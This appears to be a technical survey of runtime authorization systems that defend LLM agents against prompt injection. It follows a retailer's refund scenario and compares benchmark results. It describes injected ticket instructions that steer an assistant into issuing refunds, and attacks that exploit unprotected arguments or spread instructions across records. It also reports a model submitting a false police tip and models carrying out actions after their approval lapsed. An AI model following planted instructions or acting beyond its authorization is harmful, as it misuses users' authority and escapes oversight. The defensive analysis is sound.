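The researchers compared the two kinds of policy on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones five times each. In the results below, the program also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, a simple defense that helps on its own.

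| Protection | Attack success | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| With a list of tools chosen for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| With FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| With FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The information-flow policy, from Costa and colleagues, denies consequential calls once untrusted text is in the conversation. Checking arguments instead nearly doubled the share of tasks completed, with about the same security, but that share was still 21 percentage points lower than with repeating the request alone. The tool list in the second row, which a model picks from the user's request, let through more attacks but completed more tasks.

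AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if the agent only attempts the calls. When attacks that FORGE blocked aren't counted as successes, the attack success rate under the provenance policy was 0.2%. In all ten remaining successes, the attack made the agent recommend a certain hotel in its answer, which FORGE doesn't check because it involves no tool call. Without the repeated request, three attacks also booked an unwanted hotel. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates, and the policy had no rule about the price limit and rating the user had specified.

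These attacks are fixed and were written without knowledge of the policy. Some of the policy's rules also seem to fit the benchmark's tasks closely, so a retailer's first attempt at a policy might do worse on both security and utility.

### Customer-service tests and overhead

The airline and retail tests are closer to Dana's work, although they contain no attacker. They use τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a long written policy on matters such as cancellations and refunds. Palumbo and colleagues translated these policies into Datalog. One airline rule blocks a booking with checked bags if the customer never asked for any. The retail rules check later changes to an order against its original payment method, which is recorded from an earlier lookup.

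Across three models, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tests and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tests. Nearly all of the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model pairs in which FORGE blocked at least one call. The agent often corrected itself after the refusal. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

With 32 agents running, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's code. In the two customer-service tests, run time rose by less than 7% and cost by less than 4%. Blocked agents make extra calls to the model, which can take much longer than the check. On AgentDojo, the provenance policy raised the mean run time from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds.

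### AgentCap's run-time checks

AgentCap, whose analysis of permission combinations appeared earlier, also checks where arguments came from. Its policy engine issues each short-lived permission as a signed token, which a gateway verifies before it forwards the call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao require all seven of these conditions before the engine issues a token:

- The system hasn't suspended the agent.
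- The tool is in the catalog.
- Protected arguments have acceptable sources.
- The policy permits the purpose that the agent declares.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent holds any permissions that the tool requires first.
- The new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

The third condition helps most in distinguishing payments the user requested from payments an attacker requested. The policy author marks certain arguments, such as a payment's recipient, as protected. The author also marks the user's instruction and selected application fields as trusted, and text such as messages and documents as untrusted. AgentCap rejects a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted sources. A value that appears in both trusted and untrusted sources is acceptable, so an attacker can't block a legitimate payment just by mentioning its recipient.

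At the support desk, the retailer could protect the order number in `issue_refund`. When Dana asks for a refund on order 1001, her message supports the number. When she only asks the assistant to deal with a ticket, the number might appear only in the ticket, and AgentCap would refuse the call. The retailer could avoid this by marking the results of `search_orders` as trusted, but AgentCap would then accept any order the assistant looked up, including one it looked up because of instructions in the ticket. The trusted results would show that the order number is genuine, but not that Dana chose it.

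The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal or other anomaly cuts it by 30%, and each normal outcome raises it by 1% of the difference between the score and 1. Three anomalies in a row lower it from 0.8 to 0.274, and the system suspends the agent when the score falls below 0.3. This restrains an agent that keeps probing for weaknesses, but it could also let an attacker disrupt work. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments. One refused call would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could make a payment.

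Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injection attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Utility lost without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
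| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's written answer. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect. In the rest, the policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value came through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The last two kinds of attack exploited omissions in the policy, which a retailer with dozens of tools could easily make too.

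The researchers wrote the policies before the tests and didn't adjust them afterwards, which makes the results more credible. However, they could read the descriptions of the users' tasks while writing the policies, whereas a retailer can't list every request that a clerk will make. Each figure also comes from a single run against fixed attacks. AgentCap stopped these attacks on GPT-5.4, but that is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who looks for an unprotected argument.

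Comparing these results with FORGE's also doesn't show which system is better. AgentDojo attacks succeeded against unprotected GPT-4o 45.63% of the time here and 25.2% of the time in FORGE's tests, so the two set-ups clearly differed.

### Fixed labels in SEAgent

Under *mandatory access control*, a central policy labels people, programs and data, and users can't relabel their own data to share it more widely. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents. In its system, SEAgent, each tool's labels describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal.

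SEAgent also builds a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases. A policy describes a path through the graph and the labels at its ends. The main policy against prompt injection blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content to a tool that performs a moderately or highly sensitive write or execution. Another stops unverified agents from using sensitive tools, even through a trusted agent. This prevents a confused deputy attack in which a third-party search agent uses a smart-lock agent to open the front door.

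With the labels, the retailer doesn't have to write a rule for each pair of tools, but the labels are coarse. `read_ticket` returns unfiltered outside content, and `issue_refund` is a sensitive write, so the main policy would block every refund after the assistant had read a ticket, even one Dana had asked for.

The retailer could write a more specific policy that allows this path. SEAgent checks specific policies first and stops at the first match, so the exception would take precedence. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas Cedar denies it by default. A policy can also have SEAgent ask the user, who may choose to always allow the same pattern. If Dana chose that option in a hurry, SEAgent could then allow refunds prompted by every later ticket.

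SEAgent stopped every attack in AgentDojo and InjecAgent, while 39% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's effect on useful work with a different benchmark, API-Bank, so they have no utility figure for the benchmarks where it stopped every attack. In API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both of which involved looking something up in Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted. This would allow the two tasks, but it would also let planted instructions through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

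### Authority that only narrows

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, start from what the user first authorized. In their example, a user lets an assistant read a calendar to find free meeting times. The assistant then searches the user's email for context and messages a colleague to reschedule. The user's account has permission to search the email and send the message, but the task included neither. The paper calls this *authorization drift*.

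Their system, RAC, begins each session with a grant that lists the permitted actions, resources and purposes. Every accepted step leaves a record of the authority available to steps that use its output. For resources, the update is:

Res(Bᵢ) = Res(Bᵢ⁻) ∩ Cont(eᵢ)

Bᵢ⁻ is the authority inherited from the earlier step, and Cont(eᵢ) is what the current step allows later steps to use. Intersecting the two can remove resources but never add any, so reading the calendar can't lead to permission to read email. A blocked step leaves no record, so it can't be used to justify a later step. RAC takes these facts from the program that runs the tools and ignores the model's explanations.

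The researchers built a benchmark of 1,248 workflows, of which a correct checker should block 1,008. RAC missed none of these, while the best simpler method, which combined a tool list with a record of the resources used, missed 509. The benchmark's correct answers came from the same definition of consistency that RAC implements, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program follows its specification. On plans that a language model wrote without information about RAC, RAC blocked 207 (92.8%) of the 223 steps it should have blocked. It mostly missed steps where the replayed plan lacked evidence of where a note or file had come from.

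RAC currently requires each step after the first to build on exactly one earlier step, so it would block an email that used both the ticket and the order record. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rule rejects harmless combinations. A support desk could hardly use RAC until the researchers found a safe way to merge authority from several sources.

The following table compares how the systems handle a refund for order 1001 after the assistant has read a ticket that mentions the order. Each system uses the kind of policy that its researchers tested.

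| System | Dana asks for a refund on order 1001 | Dana asks the assistant to deal with the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, information-flow policy | deny | deny |
| FORGE, provenance policy | allow | deny |
| AgentCap, order number protected | allow | depends on whether order records count as trusted |
| SEAgent | deny | deny |
| RAC | depends on the session's grant | depends on the session's grant |

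### Totals, shared budgets and retries

A policy that traces every argument to Dana could still allow three $400 refunds on order 1002. To prevent this, the retailer needs to cap the total refunded, for example at the order's price. Palumbo and colleagues note that FORGE's policy language has no built-in notion of time, so policy writers have to implement rate limits by comparing timestamps. FORGE's event graph also covers only one session, but the refund button, other clerks' assistants and later sessions can affect the same order.

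The order system is a better place for this limit because it records every refund. It should add up the earlier refunds, compare the new total with the price, and record the new refund in a single database transaction. Otherwise two assistants could each request $400 at the same moment. Both checks would find no earlier refund, and the retailer would pay $800. Bounded Agents, Zhou and Zhang's system for tracking a session's history and budgets, has the same requirement. Its proof that limits still hold when agents work together assumes that the system admits one request at a time.

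AgentCap's budgets limit the number of calls per token. In the sample banking policy, a payment token allows one call and expires after 30 seconds. But none of the seven conditions counts the tokens an agent has already used, so the agent could apparently request another token for its next payment.

A supervisor agent can also pass part of its authority to a worker agent, whose budget may not exceed the supervisor's. This rule checks each worker's budget separately, so a supervisor with a budget of three calls could give three to each of two workers, and the rule alone wouldn't stop them from making six in total. A shared limit requires all the workers to draw on the same counter.

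Retries make totals harder to keep. Suppose the order system pays a refund but its reply gets lost, so the assistant receives an error and tries again. The second call also satisfies R1. Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. The application can attach an identifier to each intended refund and reuse it for every retry, so the order system returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The model shouldn't choose this identifier, because if it chose a new one for a retry, the order system would treat the retry as a new refund. The refund amount should also count toward the limit until the application finds out whether the payment went through.

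### The gap between decision and effect

A permission can end while work that depends on it is still under way. In Zhou and Zhang's examples, a worker agent continues after its supervisor has changed the plan, and a message is still queued after its recipient's contact details have changed. Revoking the original permission has to affect this pending work too. AgentCap checks for revocation at every link from the worker back to the original token. VERA, another system in their survey, lets an agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of delegation remains valid.

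None of this helps if the revocation comes after the check. Suppose the retailer lets a supervisor approve refunds above $500. The supervisor approves the full $620 for order 1002, the assistant prepares the refund, and the gateway confirms the approval. The supervisor then withdraws the approval just before the order system pays.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, argues for *commit-time authorization*, in which the decisive check happens when the effect becomes permanent. At least one complete justification must hold then. Its approval must still be in force and cover this exact operation, the facts behind the approval must still be true, any required earlier steps must be finished, and the agent's task must not have been canceled.

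One justification has to meet all these conditions. Suppose a supervisor approves the refund when the order record is at version 7. The record then changes to version 8, and a second supervisor approves the refund at that version but later withdraws. The first approval is still in force, and the second one refers to the current version. A program that looked for each fact separately would find both and pay, although no valid approval covers the order as it now stands. In symbols, the correct test is the first of these two:

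∃J ∀s: J satisfies s

∀s ∃J: J satisfies s

J is a justification and s is a condition. The second formula lets different justifications satisfy different conditions. Santos-Grueiro gave a computer-checked proof that each operation has a complete justification when it takes effect, provided that every operation passes through the protected service and the final check is part of the write.

Real products have had related faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the coding and personal agents Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent executed, for example because the dialog omitted some of a command's arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as when a program rewrote an approved script before it ran. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common these faults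 are in other products.

Capable models don't reliably catch such changes. In a test with five models, the prompt allowed an action only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and one of these then changed partway through the task. The table shows how often the models completed the task anyway, with an unauthorized action.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
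|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are smaller because its provider refused some requests. The strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. In some runs without a signal, the model had no way to discover the change. Even if a model checks carefully, an approval can end after its last check.

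If approvals and orders are in one database, the order system can check both while it records the refund. If a separate service holds the approvals, that service can issue a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact refund. The order system uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the payment, so nobody can use it twice. But withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued. If the reservation lasts for τ and each service's clock is off by at most ε, the order system could still accept it up to τ + 2ε after it was issued.

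A short reservation lifetime limits this risk but can block valid work. With 16 workers sharing one client program, almost every reservation with a 100-millisecond lifetime expired before the program used it. When each worker had its own program, at least 95% of requests for different records succeeded. The extra checks in Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

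Tying an approval to the record's version also catches some repeated actions. When given two approved changes to the same support ticket, all five models sent both at once. The first change advanced the ticket to a new version, so the second approval was out of date. LangChain's standard approval feature still made the second change, but CommitGate refused it. The same check would stop a second refund that relied on the first one's approval.

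It would also refuse a refund if the approval was tied to the version of the whole record and someone then corrected a typo in the delivery notes. The retailer can avoid this by tying the approval only to the order's region, date, price and earlier refunds, which are the facts that matter for the refund.

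## Calls the rules permit but the user did not want

A customer who bought a kettle on order 1001 submits a ticket asking how to descale it. The ticket also contains an instruction for support staff to refund the order in full. Dana types "Deal with this ticket," and the assistant calls `issue_refund(1001, 180)`. R1 permits a full refund on this order, but Dana did not want one.

People use "intent" to mean several different things, and a policy engine can check only some of them. So even if the refund went against Dana's intent in one of these senses, the engine may not be able to check for it.

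### Four things called intent

| Sense of "intent" | In Dana's case |
|---|---|
| What the user meant | Tell the customer how to descale the kettle |
| What the user said | "Deal with this ticket" |
| The purpose the model declares | "Refund requested by the clerk" |
| The effect of the call | The retailer pays back $180 on order 1001 |

R1 concerns only the effect. The application can also record Dana's words and the model's declared purpose, but its only record of what Dana meant is what she said and did.

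What a user means, what she types, what the model declares and what the tool does can differ even without an attacker. Dana might type 1010 when she means 1001. A model might mistakenly declare a refund for a faulty kettle when the customer had only asked a question about it. A tool with a hidden effect can do more than Dana expected or the model declared.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic described this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026).

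The police could hardly have blocked the false tip with a permission rule. A site that collects tips from the public has to accept them from strangers, and a false tip has the same fields as a true one. Whether a tip is true depends on facts about the murder, which the police don't yet have.

A rule on the model's side could have blocked the submission, but not by detecting that the tip was false. It could have prohibited sending forms to outside websites or cut off internet access altogether. Either rule would also block useful submissions. Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A narrower rule could have allowed only the sites and operations the task required, which would have blocked the tip if sending tips wasn't among them.

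R1 has the same limitation, since it permits a refund whether or not the kettle works. A rule for the task could exclude refunds when Dana only wants a question answered, but someone has to infer that from her words.

### Can a policy engine check intent?

There is a simple argument that intent can't be an ordinary input to a policy, like a region or a date:

1. The engine receives only text and other data, not what the user meant.
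2. Somebody has to interpret the text, and in an agent the model does this.
3. A model that a ticket has steered supplies a false interpretation.

If all three premises hold, a rule that depends on intent will fail in exactly the cases for which the retailer needs it.

Applications have always relied on evidence of what people want. When Dana presses the refund button beside order 1001, her click identifies the operation and the order, so nobody has to interpret a sentence. A chat message is weaker evidence because "Deal with this ticket" may or may not include a refund. The retailer can recover some of that precision by having Dana choose the order and the operation on a form.

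The second premise is true of most agents, but the retailer can avoid it by interpreting Dana's request with a separate model that doesn't read the ticket. The retailer can give that model her message before the assistant reads anything else, and turn its answer into a rule.

This also limits the third premise. A ticket can't influence a model that never receives it, although that model can still misunderstand Dana's request. The argument therefore rules out trusting a purpose declared by the model that acts, but not a policy that a separate model derives from the user's request.

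### What a declared purpose establishes

AgentCap, the system that issues a short-lived permission for each call, has the acting model declare a purpose. The policy lists the purposes it accepts for each tool. In the sample banking policy, the accepted purposes for a payment are `pay_bill` and `send_payment`. At the support desk, the list for `issue_refund` might contain `refund_damaged` and `refund_late`.

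Once the ticket has steered the assistant, the assistant can simply declare `refund_damaged`. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept this and don't treat the declaration as evidence that a call is harmless. In their system, the declaration ties a permission to one stated purpose, so the agent can't use it for another. It also leaves a record, which gives an investigator a place to start if the log shows a refund for damage and the ticket mentions none. AgentCap relies on its checks of where arguments came from, rather than on the declared purpose, to stop a payment to an attacker.

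### Task policies

A *task policy* is a temporary set of rules for one user request, narrower than the existing rules. It is meant to cover only the part of Dana's authority that she has asked the assistant to use. OAuth scopes are too coarse for this because, as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, they cover a kind of operation rather than the particular order and amount in a task.

Five systems derive narrower permissions in different ways. In Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025, *Contextual Agent Security*), a language model writes a policy before the agent starts. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does the same but lets the policy change as the agent works. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the permissions that online services already define and selects a small set for the agent's plan. In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a model turns the request into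 permissions that also specify where each sensitive argument must come from. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) prepares most of the rules before deployment and leaves only the permitted tools and resources to be set for each task.

| System | What it derives | What the derivation may draw on | When the policy may widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Allowed commands and patterns for their arguments | The request, tool documentation and context the developer trusts | Not during the task |
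| Progent | Rules on tools and arguments | At first the request and the tool list, later also tool results | After approval |
| MiniScope | A minimal set of permissions | A proposed plan | When the user approves more |
| ToolFence | Tools, sources of arguments and number of uses | The request and reviewed tool schemas | After the application or a separate model approves |
| ActGov | The tools and resources the task needs | The request | Not during the task |

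All five use ordinary software to decide on each call. A language model may help write the policy or classify facts for it, but the software applies the policy the same way every time.

### What the policy writer may read

The safest choice is to show the policy-writing model only Dana's message, so that the ticket can't influence the policy. But "Deal with this ticket" gives the model very little information, so it has to guess whether Dana would want a refund. A policy that includes refunds permits the one requested in the ticket, while a policy that leaves them out prevents the assistant from helping a customer whose kettle really is broken.

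Conseca lets the developer add trusted context to improve the guess. In the prototype, this context includes the user's email addresses and categories and the names of files and folders. Given colleagues' addresses, the model can restrict a reply to real recipients instead of to anyone at the company. But an outsider may have chosen part of this context. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address can contain instructions. The retailer would face a similar risk from the names that customers enter in their own accounts.

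Tool descriptions can also carry attacks, because each tool's developer writes them. ToolFence therefore gives the agent the developers' descriptions, but gives the policy-writing model only a separate list of schemas that the application's operator has reviewed. That list also determines whether a tool counts as reading, communicating or moving money, so the policy-writing model can't relabel a payment as a harmless lookup.

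ActGov also uses a language model during the task to classify facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The model doesn't decide whether the call may run, and it must choose from a fixed set of answers, which limits what an attacker can make it output. A wrong answer can still change the decision. If the model classified an order number from the ticket as coming from Dana, ActGov would apply the rules correctly to a false fact.

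MiniScope chooses permissions without asking a language model. Some permissions contain others, as permission to manage a mailbox contains permission to read it. MiniScope uses this structure to find the smallest set that covers the plan, as measured by a cost model. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether this set is unique. For many operations, Google lists alternative scopes, any one of which is enough, and lets the developer choose. If neither of two scopes contains the other, which one counts as smaller depends on how the cost model weighs them.

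A minimal set of permissions also depends on the plan. If the assistant proposes its plan after reading the ticket, the plan may include the refund, and the refund permission will be necessary for it. Zhou and Zhang therefore want systems to compare plans before minimizing permissions. For a goal g and a required quality q, the agent should look for a plan π such that:

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve the goal well enough, A(π) is the set of permissions a plan needs, and G is the set of permissions already granted. A plan that answers the descaling question without paying anyone fits within G even if Dana hasn't granted refunds. The agent should ask for more permissions only when no adequate plan fits within G.

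### Letting the policy widen

Often, nobody can list the necessary permissions at the start. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, Progent permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent then needs permission to read email, look up the account and post to Slack.

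After a tool call, one model decides whether the policy might need to change. It receives the user's request and the call but not the result, so text in the result can't influence this decision. If a change seems necessary, a model writes a new policy with the result in view. An automated solver then compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically if:

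A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If a new policy would allow at least one call that the old one didn't, somebody or something has to approve it. For example, restricting Slack messages to the user's account narrows the policy and needs no approval. If an email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, permitting this would widen the policy. The solver detects the change even if the attack fools the model that writes the policy.

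The solver can show that a change would widen the policy, but not whether the change should be allowed. At the support desk, the policy for the request "Deal with this ticket" might at first allow only reading, searching and replying. Adding `issue_refund(1001, 180)` widens that policy whether the customer's kettle is broken or the customer planted an instruction to issue a refund in a question about descaling. The approver therefore has to decide whether to allow the refund.

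A person can review each expansion of a Progent policy, or Progent can be set to accept all expansions or reject them all. Shi and colleagues ran their main tests with every expansion accepted automatically, to represent a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. This is a good result, but it is little evidence of how much protection the solver adds, because every expansion the solver detected was accepted. Most of the reduction came from the first policy, which lowered attack success to 2.5% with updates turned off. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

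ToolFence has a similar process for single calls. When the assistant requests a call the policy doesn't cover, the application can send the call, with its exact arguments, to a separate model. If that model approves, ToolFence adds a permission for this call, and the assistant must request it again. If a call violates an existing permission, such as a payment to a different recipient, the tool output that suggested it can't justify it.

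A retailer using Progent would also need to add R1 carefully, because Progent checks an organization's permanent policy first and the task policy only if the permanent one neither explicitly allows nor forbids the call. If the retailer wrote R1 as a permanent "allow" rule, every refund within R1 would pass without being checked against Dana's request. The retailer should write R1's limits as prohibitions, or leave R1 to the order system and use Progent only for the task policy.

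### Measured security and utility

Conseca had the smallest test, in which Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that blocked all changes.

The security test of Conseca used one planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A fixed policy can't make this distinction, because the same call is right in one task and wrong in another. Such a broad request is also dangerous, since it lets anyone who can send the user an urgent email direct the agent. One planted email isn't enough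 to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

The larger tests use AgentDojo and some newer benchmarks. AgentDyn has 60 tasks in which the agent must often follow legitimate instructions from third parties while ignoring malicious ones. AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the system, then with it. Zhang and colleagues measured Progent alongside ActGov, using DeepSeek-v4-pro. ToolFence's researchers used Qwen3-max.

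| System and benchmark | Attack success | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 6.1% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 81.6% |
| ActGov, AgentDojo | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| Progent, AgentDyn | 8.6% → 1.4% | 76.7% → 21.7% |
| ActGov, AgentDyn | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ToolFence, AgentLAB | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

Progent loses little utility on AgentDojo but most of it on AgentDyn, where the agent has to discover more during a task. ActGov does much better on AgentDyn, but it had the advantage of rules that a model and human reviewers had refined over ten rounds on half of the benchmark's attack cases. The researchers tested it on the other half. With rules prepared for AgentDojo instead, ActGov completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn's tasks. No attacks succeeded, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent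 completes so few tasks. A retailer would have to prepare ActGov using the retailer's own tasks, and do so again when those tasks changed.

ToolFence lost hardly any utility, but more than a quarter of AgentLAB's attacks still succeeded. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can spread instructions across several records, so that a harmful action looks like a necessary step in the task. The reviewing model may then approve it. Progent's expansions have the same weakness, except that a human approves them.

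### Arguments that nobody knows yet

A policy that fixes every argument in advance prevents the agent from using what it finds. If Dana asks for a refund on the customer's latest order, her request doesn't contain the order number, and a model writing the policy without the search results can't supply it. The model can leave the number open, which allows a refund on the wrong order, or guess a restriction, which may block a refund on the right one.

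When a user asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails, one of Conseca's policies guesses which emails are urgent by requiring the subject of each reply to contain the word "urgent". If a colleague wrote about an emergency under the subject "Server down", the policy would refuse a reply with that subject, even though the user wanted such emails answered.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found the same problem when they tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 68% of tasks with Progent, compared with 78% with AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values that the policy-writing model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

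A ToolFence policy can specify where an argument must come from instead of its exact value. For Dana's request, the policy could permit one refund and require the order number to come from the result of `search_orders`. If Dana had typed the order number, the policy could require that exact number. Specifying a source is more flexible, but the policy may still omit a whole step. When Li and colleagues removed the process for approving omitted calls, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8% in one test, below the 40.1% that the agent completed with no protection. The attack success rate fell only slightly, from 5.1% to 4.8%.

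The retailer would also have to check that the assistant had picked the latest order because, as with FORGE's rule about the largest file, a value can come from the correct source and still be the wrong one.

### Evidence and authority

An agent has to use the information it finds, but that information shouldn't expand what the agent is allowed to do. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence that settles a choice within a grant of permission from authority to enlarge the grant. In their example, a user allows an assistant to send a report to the contact at a partner company. A trusted directory lists Alice as that contact, which settles who should receive the report. A document the assistant reads contains a request to copy Bob as well. The document may be relevant and well meant, but its author has no authority to add a recipient.

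Suppose Dana says, "Refund the kettle on this ticket." She has permitted one refund, for the kettle. The order record supplies the arguments for the call by showing that the kettle was on order 1001 and cost $180. If the ticket also contains requests for refunds on two other orders, those refunds would go beyond what she permitted, and Dana or a supervisor has to approve them.

Restricting a source to answering "yes" or "no" leaves no room for hidden instructions, but even a one-word answer can trigger a call the user did not want. If the question is whether a supervisor has approved a refund, a "yes" can release the money, so the retailer must take the answer from a supervisor, not from a ticket.

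"Deal with this ticket" is harder, because Dana hasn't said whether her grant includes a refund. The retailer could decide in advance that the phrase covers at most one refund, on the order that the ticket system links to the ticket, and only if the customer reports damage. The ticket's text would then show whether the customer reported damage, while the retailer's own systems would identify the order. The sentence hidden in the descaling question wouldn't permit a refund unless the customer also claimed that the kettle was broken.

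A customer can make that claim falsely, just as they can lie to a human clerk. Treating the ticket as evidence rather than authority keeps it from expanding what the assistant may do, but doesn't make the evidence true. This distinction also depends on Dana clearly stating what the assistant may do. If she tells it to do whatever the customer wants, her instruction covers every demand in the ticket.

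A summary can hide where a claim came from. Suppose the assistant summarizes a long ticket as "Full refund approved for order 1001." The customer may have written that a friend in the store approved the refund, but another agent that receives only the summary can't tell this from a supervisor's approval. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement in a summary to its source and recording which decisions that source may influence.

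Even a careful record of where each value came from can't protect a user whom an attacker has deceived. In one of ToolFence's tests, the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence allowed the payment because the account number came from the user, and no check against the request could have revealed that the user meant to pay someone else. All five unauthorized calls that its strictest setting let through, out of 285, came from this task.

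### Asking the user

If the policy can't determine whether Dana wants a refund, the obvious remedy is to ask her. Her answer is still only a statement, but it refers to a specific effect, so it is much better evidence of what she wants than "Deal with this ticket."

The quality of that evidence depends on what the dialog shows her. The dialog should take the customer, the order and the amount from the retailer's records and display her original request beside them. If it also includes an explanation from the assistant, such as "Refund requested by the clerk", a steered model can use it to persuade her to approve. Zhou and Zhang propose that the dialog also show what additional access the approval grants and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

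The usual objection to permission prompts is approval fatigue. Li and colleagues note in *ToolFence* that users accept the vast majority of them. Task policies can reduce the number of prompts. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. But the remaining requests are hard to judge because useful and malicious changes look alike, and a user in the habit of approving prompts will probably approve these too.

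Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped. A system that asks Dana about every call might score perfectly on a benchmark whose simulated user always answers correctly, but at a busy support desk she would mostly learn to click "Allow" out of habit.

### Consent options broader than one click

Many agent programs offer only two ways to approve a tool call, "Allow once" and "Always allow". A tired user may choose "Always allow" to stop the interruptions, which grants far more than the current task needs. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who chooses "Always allow" when an agent wants to search a sales folder for prices. Later, the agent uses the same tool to search the user's entire home directory without asking again. It finds sensitive files and, under an equally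 broad permission for email, sends them to someone outside the company.

Their program, ConLeash, offers options between these extremes. The user can allow searches of one file, the sales folder, or a wider area. ConLeash describes each call by four properties: where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what kind of effect the call has. These form a boundary, φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩. If the user has already allowed a boundary φ′ and the new call fits inside it (φ ⊑ φ′), the call runs without a prompt. If the user has allowed only searches of the sales folder, a search of the home directory falls outside that boundary, so ConLeash prompts the user again.

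Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to external recipients. This protects them from some of the approvals they give hastily.

The researchers tested ConLeash on 984 recorded or constructed sequences of calls. It allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond what the user had allowed. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). Sixteen people also tried both ConLeash and ordinary consent dialogs, and 15 preferred ConLeash. Participants chose a lasting permission with limits 3.5 times as often as they chose an unlimited one in the ordinary dialogs.

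People evidently like having the intermediate options, but that doesn't show they choose well among them. The 16 people in the study may also have read the prompts more carefully than they would after a month of daily use. The options should still reduce the damage from a careless choice, since a lasting permission for one folder exposes less than one for every file.

For refunds, the retailer could offer Dana something similar.

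| Dana's choice | Refunds that later run without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Allow this refund | None |
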